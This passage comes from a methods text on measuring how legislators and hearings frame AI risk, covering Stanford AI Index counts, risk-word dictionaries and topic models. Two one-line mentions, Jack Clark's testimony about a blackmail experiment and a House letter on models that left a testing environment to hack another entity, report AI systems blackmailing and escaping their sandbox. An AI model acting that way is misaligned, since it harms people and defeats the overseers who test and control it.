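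Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that each picture narrows the choices that policymakers consider. People who fear extinction push for central control, accelerationists reject regulation, and some critics of present harms come to see reform as futile. If that is right, a coder should ask which picture dominates a speech, because a tally of every danger the speaker names would be misleading. Romney gave humanity and American jobs one phrase each in his list, so coding them with independent labels would give them equal weight.

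Their evidence comes from manifestos, though, which people write to argue for one outlook as strongly as possible. Legislators mix outlooks, as Krishnamoorthi did when, in about five minutes, he praised AI for helping a paralysed woman speak, attacked therapy chatbots and Chinese surveillance, and warned of a machine army. Clark told the same hearing that America could win the race to build powerful AI and had to get safety right.

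Allowing only one label per passage can change the results considerably. Suppose that 15 of 100 passages about AI raise catastrophic risk and 10 of those also raise a present harm. If coders can apply both labels, the catastrophic-risk frame appears in 15% of passages, but if they must choose one, the figure could be from 5% to 15%, depending on how they label the 10 mixed passages. Single labels would also make the two concerns seem to compete, because the data could never show them in the same passage.

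Overlapping labels let a team test whether legislators who warn of extinction ignore discrimination. If they do, the two codes will seldom occur together. A team that cares about emphasis can add a column for the dominant frame or use the zero-to-two scale. Acceleration needs its own code because it is not a risk frame in the sense used here. At the June 2025 hearing, for example, Thomas Mahnken warned about the danger of too little AI. He said America could fail "if we take counsel of our fears" and let China overtake it.

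## The AI Index and other counts of AI mentions

Coding passages one by one is slow, and the best-known figures on legislators and AI come from a much simpler method, counting mentions of AI. The AI Index is a yearly report from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) reports 1,889 mentions of AI in the legislative proceedings of 75 countries and territories in 2024, up 21.3% from 1,557 in 2023.

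To get these figures, the researchers searched the minutes or debates on the websites of congresses and parliaments for "artificial intelligence" in the local language, and counted each session that contained the phrase once. A session with a hundred uses therefore adds one to the total, as does a session in which a single minister used the phrase in a list. Stanford HAI's web summary, *Policy and Governance* (2025), reports the 21.3% rise in "AI mentions" without explaining this method, so many readers will mistake 1,889 for a count of remarks.

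### Words, speeches and sessions

The choice of unit can determine whether a series rises or falls. In the first year of an imaginary parliament, nine members each say "artificial intelligence" ten times in a single debate on an AI bill, and one member says it twice on another day. In the second year there is no such debate, but the phrase comes up briefly at six sessions. In the third year members discuss AI on only one day, but they spend that whole session on whether it could wipe out humanity.

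| Year | Uses of the phrase | Speeches containing it | Sessions containing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92 | 10 | 2 |
| 2 | 15 | 10 | 6 |
| 3 | 240 | 30 | 1 |

From the first year to the second, uses fall by 84%, speeches stay level and sessions triple. The third year has the most talk about AI, and all of the talk about catastrophe, but the fewest sessions. The counts differ because uses mostly reflect long debates about AI itself, while sessions reflect how widely AI comes up in debates about other topics.

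When sessions are counted, one member who mentions AI repeatedly in a debate can't inflate the total. It also matters less that the search misses the abbreviation "AI", because a session counts if just one person uses the full phrase. But the count can't exceed the number of sessions. If a chamber sits 150 times a year and AI already comes up at almost every sitting, the count can barely rise, however much more members say about it.

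### What happened to the 2023 figure

The figure of 1,557 for 2023 differs from the 2,175 that Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) had given a year earlier. For 2022, Stanford HAI's *2023 AI Index Report* (2023) gave 1,340, and the next edition gave 1,247.

| Edition | Countries and territories | Earlier year | Latest year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 81 | 1,547 (2021) | 1,340 (2022) | −13% |
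| 2024 | 80 | 1,247 (2022) | 2,175 (2023) | +74% |
| 2025 | 75 | 1,557 (2023) | 1,889 (2024) | +21% |

HAI says in a footnote to the 2025 edition that it "slightly adjusted" its method by counting sessions, which led to "minor differences from previous totals". The revised total for 2023 is 618 mentions, or 28%, lower. By the revised count, mentions rose by 21% from 2023 to 2024, but comparing the latest figure from each edition gives a 13% fall. The smaller number of countries probably explains little of the gap, since those that dropped out include Angola, Bhutan and Samoa, though also Israel.

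The revision also changed which country came first. In the 2024 edition, the United Kingdom led with 1,490 mentions from 2016 to 2023, followed by Spain with 886 and the United States with 868. In the 2025 edition, Spain led with 1,200, and the United Kingdom's total fell by more than half to 710, though it should have grown because the count covers one more year.

Spain's figures don't seem to have changed. The 2025 edition gives Spain 314 mentions for 2024, and 886 plus 314 is exactly 1,200. The most likely explanation is that the Spanish parliament's search page already returned one result per session, while the British parliament's returned several. If so, the old ranking compared different units in different countries. The earlier reports do little to rule this out. The 2023 edition labels its chart "mentions" but describes the same numbers in the text as proceedings that contain mentions.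 The 2024 edition adds that when a database could be searched only by title, the researchers used the website's general search instead.

### Rankings without a denominator

By the revised method, Spain had the most mentions in 2024 with 314, followed by Ireland with 145 and Australia with 123. These counts don't show which country's legislators are most interested in AI, because they aren't adjusted for the number of sessions each parliament held, which HAI doesn't report. If, for example, Spain had held 1,500 sessions, counting committees, and Ireland had held 500, AI would have come up at 21% of Spanish sessions and 29% of Irish ones.

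The totals in the 2023 and 2024 editions imply that Spain had only about 54 mentions of AI in 2023, the year after ChatGPT came out, compared with 273 in 2022 and 314 in 2024. The drop may reflect fewer parliamentary sessions rather than a brief loss of interest in AI, because Spain dissolved its parliament in May 2023 for an early election and had no new government until November.

The searches also cover different parts of each legislature. HAI links to the National Assembly for France and to the Senate for the Czech Republic, so each count seems to leave out the other chamber. The link for Belgium leads to the regional parliament of Brussels. For Japan, the 2023 edition quotes a remark from a parliamentary commission on the constitution, so at least some committee work counts there. Spain's 314 sessions must include committees too, because no chamber sits that often. China's National People's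 Congress meets once a year and doesn't publish full proceedings, so the researchers searched only the premier's annual report on the government's work. Under the session rule, China's count can presumably be no higher than one a year.

A corpus of complete debates avoids most of these problems because it also includes speeches that are not about AI, which lets researchers calculate AI's share of all speeches. Later work used this approach to estimate that share in 33 parliaments.

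HAI's other series on mentions covers reports by committees of the US Congress. The researchers searched Congress.gov for "artificial intelligence" and filtered the results to committee reports. They found 136 mentions in the 118th Congress (2023–24), up 83.8% from the previous Congress. These are probably 136 reports that contain the phrase at least once, since such a search returns documents. This series also lacks a denominator. Without the number of reports issued in each Congress, readers can't tell whether AI took up a larger share of committees' work.

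Timing affects this series as well. The 2024 edition counted 48 mentions when the 118th Congress was about half over, so its chart showed a drop from the previous Congress. The edition warned readers about this and predicted a record if mentions continued at the same rate. The final count was 136, compared with the 96 that doubling 48 would give. Committees may have become more interested in AI during 2024, or they may file more of their reports late in a Congress.

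The committees with the most mentions are another reason for caution. From 2001 to 2023, the Appropriations Committee led in both chambers, with 52 mentions in the House and 25 in the Senate. The House Science Committee had 34. The Appropriations committees decide how much money agencies get, and their reports cover programmes one by one. A line about AI in such a report is evidence that some agency had an AI project, but it may not reflect any view about AI's dangers.

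### Witnesses in place of mentions

Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026), the policy chapter of the following year's report, contains neither series on mentions, so both end in 2024. It instead counts witnesses at congressional hearings on AI. There were 5 in 2017, 18 in 2022, 131 in 2023 and 102 in 2025. The chapter stresses the twentyfold growth since 2017, but the number fell 22% from 2023 to 2025.

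According to the method notes in Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), researchers searched the titles and descriptions of hearings for terms such as "artificial intelligence", "machine learning", "algorithm" and "automation", and then checked by hand that AI was the central focus. This produced 107 hearings with 425 witness appearances, or about four per hearing. Witnesses are counted once for each hearing at which they testified.

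The number of witnesses mostly tracks the number of AI hearings because panels are usually small. At four witnesses per hearing, 102 witnesses would mean about 26 hearings. The witness count could still rise without more hearings if committees invited larger panels, so a count of hearings would be easier to interpret.

According to the notes, the data run through the 119th Congress "as of Jan. 30, 2025". That Congress first met on 3 January 2025, so all 102 of the year's witnesses would have had to testify within four weeks. The date is almost certainly a mistake for January 2026. It should still be corrected, because readers who trust it will think the 2025 figure covers only one month and that interest in AI was growing extremely fast.

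The chapter also sorts witnesses by sector. Industry's share rose from 13% in the 115th Congress (2017–18) to 37% in the 119th, while government's fell from 35% to 10% and academia's from 26% to 15%. The chapter calls industry the largest group, which is true only if "other", a category with 38% that includes civil society and nonprofit organisations, doesn't count as a group. The shares for the 115th Congress may also be based on very few witnesses. The rounded figures fit a total of 23, with 3 from industry, though they fit some larger totals too.

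A witness's sector does not reliably indicate their views on catastrophic risk. Jack Clark of Anthropic, who sits on the AI Index's steering committee, told the House about the blackmail experiment, while William Dally of Nvidia dismissed uncontrollable AI as science fiction. Both work in industry, so a rise in industry's share of witnesses could mean more warnings or more dismissals.

### Counting laws two ways

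HAI has counted laws for longer than it has counted witnesses, and in 2026 it also changed how it counts laws. Until then, it counted any national law that contained the phrase "artificial intelligence", so even a passing mention was enough. HAI used a similar test for US states. The 2023 edition lists California's Budget Act of 2022 among AI-related laws because it gave $1.3 million to a university childcare centre, partly for an "artificial intelligence mixed-reality classroom".

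The 2024 edition dealt with this by having two people rate each national law's relevance to AI as low, medium or high, with a third to settle disagreements. Of the 28 laws passed in 2023, they rated 2 as high and 18 as medium, leaving 8 that mentioned AI only in passing. They also marked laws of medium or high relevance as expansive if they built up a country's AI capabilities and restrictive if they limited its use. "Restrictive" is the closest the AI Index has to a code for risk, but it doesn't distinguish between kinds of risk. It would apply both to a law that sets rules for facial recognition, which is HAI's example, and to a law meant to prevent human extinction.

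For the 2026 edition, HAI worked with Digital Policy Alert, a group that tracks digital regulation, and limited the series to the G20 countries. The new method has four stages:

1. An AI agent goes through a fixed list of legislative websites, searches each in the local language for terms such as "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" and "algorithm", and collects the addresses of pages that look like legislation.
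2. Google's Gemini, a large language model, reads each document and decides whether it is legislation relevant to AI and what type of document it is. Anything below a set threshold of relevance is dropped.
3. The model reads the remaining laws again and records details such as the sectors affected, the responsible agencies, the law's status and its aims, which may include safety or promoting innovation.
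4. In a last pass, the model copies out the passages that support its earlier decisions.

HAI's staff then reviewed the remaining laws. The quotations make this review much easier, because a person can check a decision against a few sentences without rereading the whole law. The review improves precision by removing false positives, but it doesn't improve recall, because it can't find laws that the model wrongly discarded in stage two. HAI could estimate recall by having people read a random sample of the discarded pages. This would take extra work, because the system stores only the address and the decision for those pages, not the full text.

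The effect of the new method is large, as a comparison of five countries shows.

| Country | 2025 edition (laws passed 2016–24) | 2026 edition (laws passed 2016–25) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 27 | 25 |
| Russia | 20 | 5 |
| South Korea | 13 | 17 |
| United Kingdom | 10 | 6 |
| Japan | 4 | 10 |

The second column covers an extra year, so a count could fall only if the method changed. Russia's fell from 20 laws to 5, presumably because most of the original 20 mentioned AI without being about it. Japan's more than doubled, and new laws can explain only part of that, since the whole G20 passed just 11 in 2025. The wider list of search terms may have found Japanese laws that the single phrase had missed. The 2026 chapter warns that its numbers may differ from those of the year before, but some conclusions change too. The 2025 edition found that countries with more mentions of AI tended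 to have more AI laws, and named Russia as an exception. With 5 laws instead of 20, Russia might not have been one.

The figures for US states have a different problem, because HAI describes how it selected the laws in two incompatible ways. In the 2026 chapter, HAI reports 150 state laws in 2025 and states in a footnote that it counts only those whose final text includes the phrase "artificial intelligence". In the full report's method notes, HAI gives the same rule but then states that it added laws from a tracker run by MultiState, a government-relations firm, "even if they did not specifically reference" the phrase. If the notes are right, some of the 150 laws do not include the phrase.

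It matters which account is true, because the number of laws added from an outside tracker can grow as the tracker improves, even if states pass laws at the same rate. HAI first reported that states passed 38 AI-related laws in 2023, but a year later it put the 2023 total at 49. Other organisations track AI bills by their own rules, so their totals will also differ.

### Attention and framing

All of these series measure attention to AI. They can show that legislatures took up the subject much more after 2022, and the jump from 18 witnesses to 131 is strong evidence that they did. None of the series records whether a speaker presented AI as a danger, or which danger the speaker described.

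The five examples of mentions that HAI published in the 2023 edition show that a mention implies little about how the speaker discussed AI. A Zambian minister described a weather forecasting system. An Australian minister talked about investment in manufacturing. In Brazil, a deputy arguing for parents' right to work from home cited a book on "professions that will be extinct". A member of Japan's upper house raised discrimination and voter manipulation, and the British MP Angela Eagle asked whether automated systems might build in discrimination.

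Under the definitions used so far, the last two carry an AI risk frame, the Brazilian one arguably does, and none concerns catastrophe. HAI picked them for geographic variety, so they are not a random sample, but each counts as much toward the total as a speech about human extinction would. The total rose by 332 sessions, from 1,557 to 1,889, but it does not measure whether those sessions framed AI as a risk.

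In its hearing data, HAI assigns each witness to one of twelve subject areas, none of which covers catastrophic risk. General AI governance has the most witnesses, with 113, followed by national security and defence with 74. The others include finance, health, energy, education, and "user risks, rights, and protections", which had 20 witnesses in the House. Warnings of catastrophe could fall under at least three of the twelve, mixed with testimony on procurement, military rivalry or consumer fraud.

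The House hearing of June 2025 on AI and the Chinese Communist Party would most naturally fall under national security. Mark Beall and Thomas Mahnken would then share a category, just as they would in a word count. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi would not appear, because the series includes only witnesses.

HAI's list of 107 hearings would still be a useful starting point for a study of frames. It gives the date, title and witnesses of each hearing, and a researcher could collect the transcripts and code them. Its weakness is that a hearing must have AI as its central focus to be included. The Senate hearing at which Jeff Alstott warned of an AI-assisted pandemic was about advanced technology in general. Someone applying the rule strictly could leave it out, and the study would then miss some of the plainest statements about catastrophic risk that senators have heard.

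## Dictionaries of risk words

A search for "artificial intelligence" finds talk about AI, and a search for a longer list of words, which researchers call a dictionary, can partly identify a frame. Researchers can apply a dictionary to a million speeches as easily as to a hundred, and anyone can trace a count back to the words that produced it.

### From seed words to a score

A dictionary begins with seed words, the terms that come to mind first or that earlier studies used. For catastrophic risk from AI, they might be "existential risk", "extinction", "loss of control", "superintelligence" and "catastrophic". The researcher then expands the list, often by reading passages that contain the seed words and noting what other terms the speakers use.

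The next step is to set the matching rules. In January 2026, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked the British government about a moratorium on "superintelligent AI" (Hansard, 2026). An exact search for "superintelligence" would miss his question, but the wildcard superintelligen*, which matches any ending, would find it. Wildcards can also match too much, as extinct* would with the Brazilian deputy's book about "professions that will be extinct".

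Since most risk words usually have nothing to do with AI, researchers often require an AI term nearby, such as in the same paragraph or within 20 words. If the allowed distance is too large, the count can include unrelated remarks. For example, on 25 February 2026, Senator Chris Murphy said that the Department of Homeland Security was "out of control", according to the Congressional Record (2026). Two pages later, that day's Record has a speech on AI companies' spending on data centers. If "out of control" were on the list, a rule that accepted an AI term anywhere in the document would count Murphy's remark, but a same-paragraph rule would not.

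The last step is scoring. The simplest score is 1 if a text contains any listed term and 0 if it contains none. A finer score is a rate per thousand words:

score = 1,000 × (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / N

Here c is the number of times each of the k terms appears, w is that term's weight, and N is the number of words in the text. If every weight is 1, a 500-word statement with two listed terms scores 4, and 5,000 words of testimony with five listed terms score 1. Dividing by length keeps the testimony from scoring higher merely because it is longer, but it also means that one clear warning in a long text barely raises the score. Scoring each paragraph as 1 or 0 and reporting the share that score 1 is a reasonable compromise.

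### Economic, geopolitical and ethical frames in Congress

Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, used dictionaries to measure how members of Congress framed AI on Twitter from January 2017 to December 2019. Tweets are much shorter than hearing testimony, but the study is a useful model because Schiff published the full word lists and tested them against hand coding.

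Schiff found accounts for 639 of the 645 members who served in those years and collected about 1.1 million tweets. To find the ones about AI, Schiff started with 100 keywords from an earlier study and added others, such as "deepfakes". Schiff kept a keyword only if it appeared at least ten times and at least 75% of the tweets containing it were about AI. This left 1,477 tweets from 291 members. The final list reflected a broad definition of AI that included self-driving cars and facial recognition.

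Schiff used three more dictionaries to identify the frames. The innovation frame covers growth, investment and other economic effects. The competition frame covers geopolitical rivalry, especially with China, and military uses. The ethics frame covers bias, privacy, safety and other social concerns. Schiff took seed words from earlier studies, looked for others in the tweets, and checked the variants of each word, since "moral" was a good sign of ethical talk but "morale" was not. A word qualified if at least 75% of its uses in a random sample fitted the frame. A tweet was assigned every frame for which it contained at least one listed word.

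That rule tests each word's precision but can't show how many tweets the whole list misses. So Schiff also coded 1,000 randomly chosen congressional tweets by hand and compared the results with those from the dictionaries.

| Frame | Tweets flagged | Share of AI tweets | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation | 417 | 28% | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Ethics | 413 | 28% | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
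| Competition | 187 | 13% | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.87 |

These scores are very good for such a simple method. They may be slightly too high, because Schiff both built the lists and coded the test tweets, and adjusted the lists during the research as their performance improved.

The dictionaries flagged four more tweets for innovation than for ethics, but they missed a larger share of the ethics tweets. Multiplying each count by its precision and dividing by its recall gives about 465 tweets for ethics and 417 for innovation, so ethics was probably the more common frame.

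The same lists gave very different results for longer texts. Schiff applied them to 5,773 New York Times articles that mentioned AI, and they flagged 90% for innovation, 68% for ethics and 69% for competition. The innovation list includes ordinary words such as "growth", "potential" and "rise", and a full-length article is likely to contain at least one of them, though articles may also cover more sides of a subject than tweets can. Schiff did not check the articles by hand. Testimony can be as long as an article, so a researcher who uses these lists for hearings should apply them to paragraphs and test them again.

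None of the three frames' word lists isolates warnings of catastrophe. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi's "rogue AI army that has broken loose from human control" would count as both competition, because of "army", and ethics, because of "human control". Senator Maggie Hassan's warning about terrorists with unconventional weapons would count as competition because of "weapons", and Danielle Coffey's "existential threat to our industry" would count as ethics because of "threat". Schiff notes that an "AI safety" frame, which includes existential risk, became more prominent in the 2020s. Measuring that frame requires a separate list.

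### Five terms on six passages

The five seed terms do poorly on the six test passages coded earlier. The table shows results for exact matching and for a looser version that uses the wildcards existential*, extinct*, superintelligen* and catastroph* and also matches any form of "lose" or "loss" close to "control".

| Passage | Invocation? | Exact terms | With wildcards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alstott | Yes | Miss | Miss |
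| Hassan | Yes | Hit: "catastrophic" | Hit |
| Lofgren | Yes | Miss: "existential risks" is plural | Hit |
| Sag | Yes, narrowly | Miss | Miss |
| Coffey | No | Correctly left out | False hit: "existential threat" |
| Krishnamoorthi | Yes | Miss | Miss |

Exact matching flags one passage, correctly, so its precision is 100%, but it misses four of the five invocations, so its recall is 20%. The wildcards raise recall to 40% and lower precision to 67%. The best choice for this set would be "existential risk*", which matches Representative Zoe Lofgren's plural and still excludes Coffey. But it would miss any speaker who called AI an existential threat to humanity. Six passages are far too few to estimate how the list would perform on a whole corpus, but the list's errors here are typical.

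### Hits that are wrong

Risk words also match passages that aren't about AI. A senator might speak of catastrophic storms, or call a trade deal an existential threat to farmers. Requiring an AI term nearby removes most of these false hits, but it doesn't help when the passage is about AI and the harm is something else. In written testimony for the June 2025 hearing on AI and the Chinese Communist Party, Beall (2025) wrote that headlines about the AI race with China had partly woken people up to "the existential challenge in front of us". The codebook excludes rivalry with another state by itself, but the dictionary would still count this passage because existential* matches and "AI" is in the previous sentence. Beall also warned the committee about loss of control, so a count of speakers would classify him correctly even though this match is false.

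"Superintelligence" has a similar problem. In February 2026, Baroness Berger asked when superintelligent AI would arrive and how it would affect the country. Lord Leong began the government's reply by saying that some experts thought AI could surpass human abilities by 2030, with a significant impact on the economy and national security (Hansard, 2026). This passage is a hit, but it doesn't meet the codebook's definition, because a large economic impact need not be a catastrophe.

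Titles also cause false hits. An MP opening a debate on AI safety thanked the writer of *Driven to Extinction: The Terminal Logic of Superintelligence*, according to the speech text in Westminster Brief's *AI Safety*, and the thank-you contains two listed terms but no warning. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* reports that Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, has introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. Each time someone says the bill's name, the count will rise by one unless the researcher excludes the name.

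Negation is harder to deal with. Under the codebook, "AI will not cause our extinction" is an invocation, so the hit is correct in a count of invocations but would be wrong in a count of worried speakers. Dropping every hit that has "not" or "cannot" in front of it would also remove "we cannot ignore the risk of extinction". A rule that treated "so-called" as a sign of doubt would delete Hassan's "so-called catastrophic risks", the only correct hit from exact matching in the table.

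Quotations pose the same difficulty. In a debate recorded in Hansard's *AI Systems* (2026), Lord Fairfax of Cameron quoted a statement by scientists and company heads that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. He then said it should be *the* global priority, so excluding quoted words would remove part of his own argument. The House of Lords Library reported, without taking a side, that experts disagree about "when, if ever" loss of control will become a significant risk. Both texts contain listed terms, but a dictionary can't distinguish Lord Fairfax's endorsement from the Library's neutral report.

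### Warnings that the list misses

Speakers can describe a catastrophe without using any of the five terms. Fairfax quoted the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, on AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control". His speech would still count because he also mentioned extinction and superintelligence, but a speech with only the MI5 wording would not. At the April 2026 roundtable, Representative Eli Crane asked about humanity's destruction, and neither his question nor Robert Atkinson's reply contains a listed term.

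A dictionary flags a passage that contains any one of its terms, so it finds passages with specialist vocabulary more easily. Representative Jill Tokuda told the June 2025 hearing that artificial superintelligence was one of the "largest existential threats" the country faced, as reported in Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*. A search for "existential risk" would miss her remark, but "superintelligence" would match it. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy told the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights that its members had to separate everyday issues such as privacy from "existential risks and suffering risks". A search for "existential risk" would find his remark if it allowed plurals. A short dictionary is therefore more likely to detect speakers who know the field's jargon than those who fear the same outcome but describe it in ordinary words.

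Vocabulary also changes over time. In August 2026, 19 House members wrote a letter, posted by Rep. Casar's office, about models that "left the testing environment to hack another entity". A word list based on 2023 hearings might not include any phrase like this. The letter also warns of a "catastrophe", which a search for "catastrophic" wouldn't match.

A fixed list can produce a false trend when speakers change their wording. Suppose that 100 passages discuss catastrophic risk in each of two years. If 60 of them use a listed term in the first year and 40 do in the second, the count falls by a third, although concern hasn't changed. Building the list from the later year's speeches would probably have the opposite effect. To avoid both errors, a researcher needs to draw terms from every period and measure recall separately in each.

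A term can also spread because campaigners promote it. Fairfax thanked ControlAI, a campaign group, for helping him prepare his speech, and Hunt thanked it for its support. ControlAI also drew up Sobel's bill. If "superintelligence" becomes more common in the British record, part of the rise may reflect the group's choice of words. Some speakers who adopt the term might previously have expressed the same fear in other words, while others might not have raised it at all.

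### Finding better words

The simplest remedy is to read keywords in context, checking each hit with a few words on either side and discarding the wrong ones. This removes false hits such as Murphy's remark and the book title. At 15 seconds each, 2,000 hits would take a little over eight hours. But like the staff review of laws for the AI Index, it can't improve recall.

Thinking harder about the list doesn't help much either. King, Lam and Roberts (2017), in *Computer-Assisted Keyword and Document Set Discovery from Unstructured Text*, asked 43 people, mostly politics students, for words that would select tweets about Obamacare from 10,000 tweets containing "healthcare". The median person listed 8 words. Together they listed 149 different words, but 66% of these appeared on only one person's list, and no two lists were the same. In a second test, on the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, King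 and colleagues used each person's list to select tweets and measured their average sentiment. Some lists made the public response look very negative and others made it look fairly positive. Two teams with different lists of AI risk words could get results that differ just as much.

King and colleagues point out that people are poor at recalling words but good at recognizing them, so their method has a computer suggest words for a person to choose from. Applied to AI hearings, it would work like this:

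1. The researcher makes a reference set of passages that clearly concern the subject, such as those with "existential risk" near an AI term. The remaining AI passages form the search set.
2. The computer trains several classifiers, programs that learn to sort texts from examples, to distinguish the reference set from a sample of the search set.
3. The classifiers then go through the whole search set. Passages that they wrongly assign to the reference set become the target set, because they resemble the known examples despite lacking the original keyword.
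4. The computer ranks words by how well they separate the target set from the rest of the search set.
5. The researcher reads the ranked words, adds the useful ones to the search and repeats the process.

The third step uses the classifiers' mistakes to find candidate words. If Krishnamoorthi's passage resembles the known examples, "rogue" might rank high on the list even though nobody had thought of it.

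In a test on the Boston tweets, King and colleagues ran the method once with no human choosing words. Its top 145 words had about the same recall as the 145 words from all 43 people combined, and generally higher precision. The method also made mistakes, such as putting the bombers' surname among the words unrelated to the attack.

About 30% of the search set in that test was relevant. When King and colleagues reduced the share to as little as 1%, precision fell quickly after the first few words. Since catastrophic risk is rare even in speeches about AI, a researcher should probably limit the search set to AI passages and expect only a few good suggestions. The method also takes more time and programming than making a list by hand. Someone still has to judge the suggested words.

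Researchers can also find candidate words with word embeddings, as Schiff did to expand the frame dictionaries. An embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, learned from the words that usually appear around it. The computer measures the similarity of two words by the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction. A researcher can enter "catastrophic" and review the words most similar to it.

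Using word embeddings to suggest dictionary terms is quick, but words that appear in similar contexts don't always mean the same thing. The neighbours of "catastrophic" could include "devastating", which might be useful, and "hurricane", which would not be. Embeddings also need many examples of a word to place it well, so they are weakest for new terms. An embedding trained on text from before 2023 can't suggest a phrase that became common in 2026.

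A related tool searches by meaning without producing a word list. *Parlex*, from the UK government's DSIT, describes such a system for parliamentary records, intended partly to find relevant material that keyword searches might miss. This kind of system could help a researcher find paraphrases like the MI5 wording. It is less suitable for counting, because the researcher has to decide how similar a passage must be to be included, and wrong results are harder to explain than with keywords.

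### Words that mark a group or a period

Comparing two sets of texts can also reveal vocabulary that a list lacks. Looking at the most common words rarely helps. The University of Helsinki's *Exploring parliamentary AI debates with computational text analysis* describes a project whose word cloud of British debates on AI was uninformative because it was full of standard parliamentary language.

*Fightin' Words* (Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn, 2008) uses US Senate speeches on abortion from 1999 and 2000 to show why simple comparisons of word rates fail. Ranking words by the difference between the two parties' rates put "to" at the top of the Democratic list and "the" at the top of the Republican one, because very common words show large differences by chance. Deleting common words in advance would also remove "her", which has clear political content in a debate on abortion.

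Ratios have the opposite problem, because rare words produce extreme ratios from only a few uses. The odds of a Republican using a variant of "baby" were 5.4 times those of a Democrat, which is informative, but the ratio for "April" was higher, at 7.4.

Monroe and colleagues deal with both problems by dividing the difference by its uncertainty. For a word used y₁ times among n₁ words in the first group and y₂ times among n₂ words in the second, the weighted log-odds ratio is:

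δ = log[(y₁ + a) / (n₁ + A − y₁ − a)] − log[(y₂ + a) / (n₂ + A − y₂ − a)]

variance ≈ 1/(y₁ + a) + 1/(y₂ + a)

z = δ / √variance

The number a is a prior count, added as if the researcher had already seen the word about that many times in each group, and A is the sum of these counts for all words. Monroe and colleagues recommend making a proportional to how often the word appears in general speech. This pulls each word's score toward "no difference" between the groups unless the evidence is strong.

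Suppose a researcher has 200,000 words of AI hearings from each of two years and sets A at 10,000. In general speech, "the" makes up 5% of words, so its prior count is 500. The prior counts for "superintelligence" and "canary" are 1 and 0.1.

| Word | Uses, later year | Uses, earlier year | Difference | δ | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 10,100 | 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.7 |
| superintelligence | 60 | 10 | 50 | 1.71 | 5.2 |
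| canary | 4 | 0 | 4 | 3.71 | 1.2 |

The raw difference ranks "the" first and the log-odds ratio ranks "canary" first, but the z-score ranks "superintelligence" first by a wide margin. A common cutoff is a z-score above 1.96 or below -1.96, but in a 10,000-word vocabulary up to about 500 words could pass it by chance, so the ranking is more useful than the cutoff.

The z-scores also overstate certainty when one speaker repeats a word, because the formula treats each use as separate evidence. If one witness accounted for 50 of the 60 uses of "superintelligence", the word's score would mostly reflect the committee's choice of witness. Counting how many speakers used each high-scoring word takes only a few minutes.

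The method needs groups that the researcher already knows, such as parties or years. It can suggest words for a dictionary by comparing passages coded as catastrophic with other AI passages, but someone has to code the passages first. The words it finds are distinctive but not necessarily alarming. For example, a comparison of 2026 with 2023 would probably rank the names of new AI models near the top.

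### Ratings and impressions of Congress

Some claims about how often Congress discusses catastrophic risk come from language models rather than word counts. *What Washington Says About AGI*, posted in January 2026, rates members of Congress on how seriously they take artificial general intelligence (AGI), their concern about existential risk and their focus on competition with China. The author used one language model to search the web for each member's statements and another to score the results. Few members had made public statements that took AGI seriously, and those who had showed no obvious partisan split.

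The model found no substantial quotes about AI for 151 members, and the author left them out of the plot. Any average would therefore describe only members with usable quotes, and would probably be higher than one that counted the other 151 as silent. The search also covered public statements made outside Congress, so a member's rating could come from an interview.

Commentators offer looser estimates. In *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz reported "almost zero mentions" of catastrophic risk at a hearing where much of the talk was about winning the AI race. This was his impression as a listener, and he gave no word list or total. He could be right, and a careful listener would notice paraphrases that a dictionary misses. But nobody can compare his estimate with another hearing until someone codes both transcripts by the same rules.

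## Topic models

Unlike a dictionary, a topic model doesn't require anyone to choose the words in advance, and it needs no labelled examples. The researcher supplies a collection of texts and usually sets the number of topics. The program finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same texts and estimates how much of each text belongs to each group. From AI hearings, it might produce one list with "China", "military" and "chips" and another with "artist", "copyright" and "music". The researcher reads the lists, names them "rivalry with China" and "copyright", and can plot each topic's share of testimony by year.

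Topic models can also process millions of documents for a small fraction of the cost of a large language model, which has to read every document separately (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Disentangling Similarity and Relatedness in Topic Models*).

### Latent Dirichlet allocation

The classic topic model is latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which David Blei, Andrew Ng and Michael Jordan published in 2003. It treats every text as if a simple random process had written it:

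1. Draw the text's topic shares, such as 70% rivalry and 30% regulation.
2. For each word in the text, draw a topic according to those shares.
3. Draw the word itself from that topic's list of word probabilities.

In symbols, for word number i of text t:

θₜ ~ Dirichlet(α) and φₖ ~ Dirichlet(β)

zₜᵢ ~ Categorical(θₜ)

wₜᵢ ~ Categorical(φ of topic zₜᵢ)

Here θₜ is the text's list of topic shares, φₖ is the list of word probabilities for topic k, z is the topic drawn and w is the word. "Categorical" means drawing one item from a list with given probabilities. A Dirichlet distribution produces lists of shares that add up to 1. A small α makes texts with only a few topics more likely, and a small β does the same for topics with only a few common words.

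Nobody writes testimony this way, but the assumption lets a computer reason backward from words to topics. Suppose there are two topics with these word probabilities:

| Word | In "rivalry" | In "regulation" |
|---|---|---|
| china | 4% | 0.5% |
| control | 2% | 3% |
| rules | 0.5% | 3% |

The word "china" has a probability of 4% in the rivalry topic and 0.5% in the regulation topic. In a text that is 70% rivalry and 30% regulation, the chance that any given word is "china" is therefore 0.7 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.005, or 2.95%. Rivalry contributes 2.8 of those 2.95 percentage points, so an occurrence of "china" has a 95% chance of belonging to the rivalry topic. For "control", the chance is only 61%, because the word is used in both topics, as in "arms control" and "control of companies".

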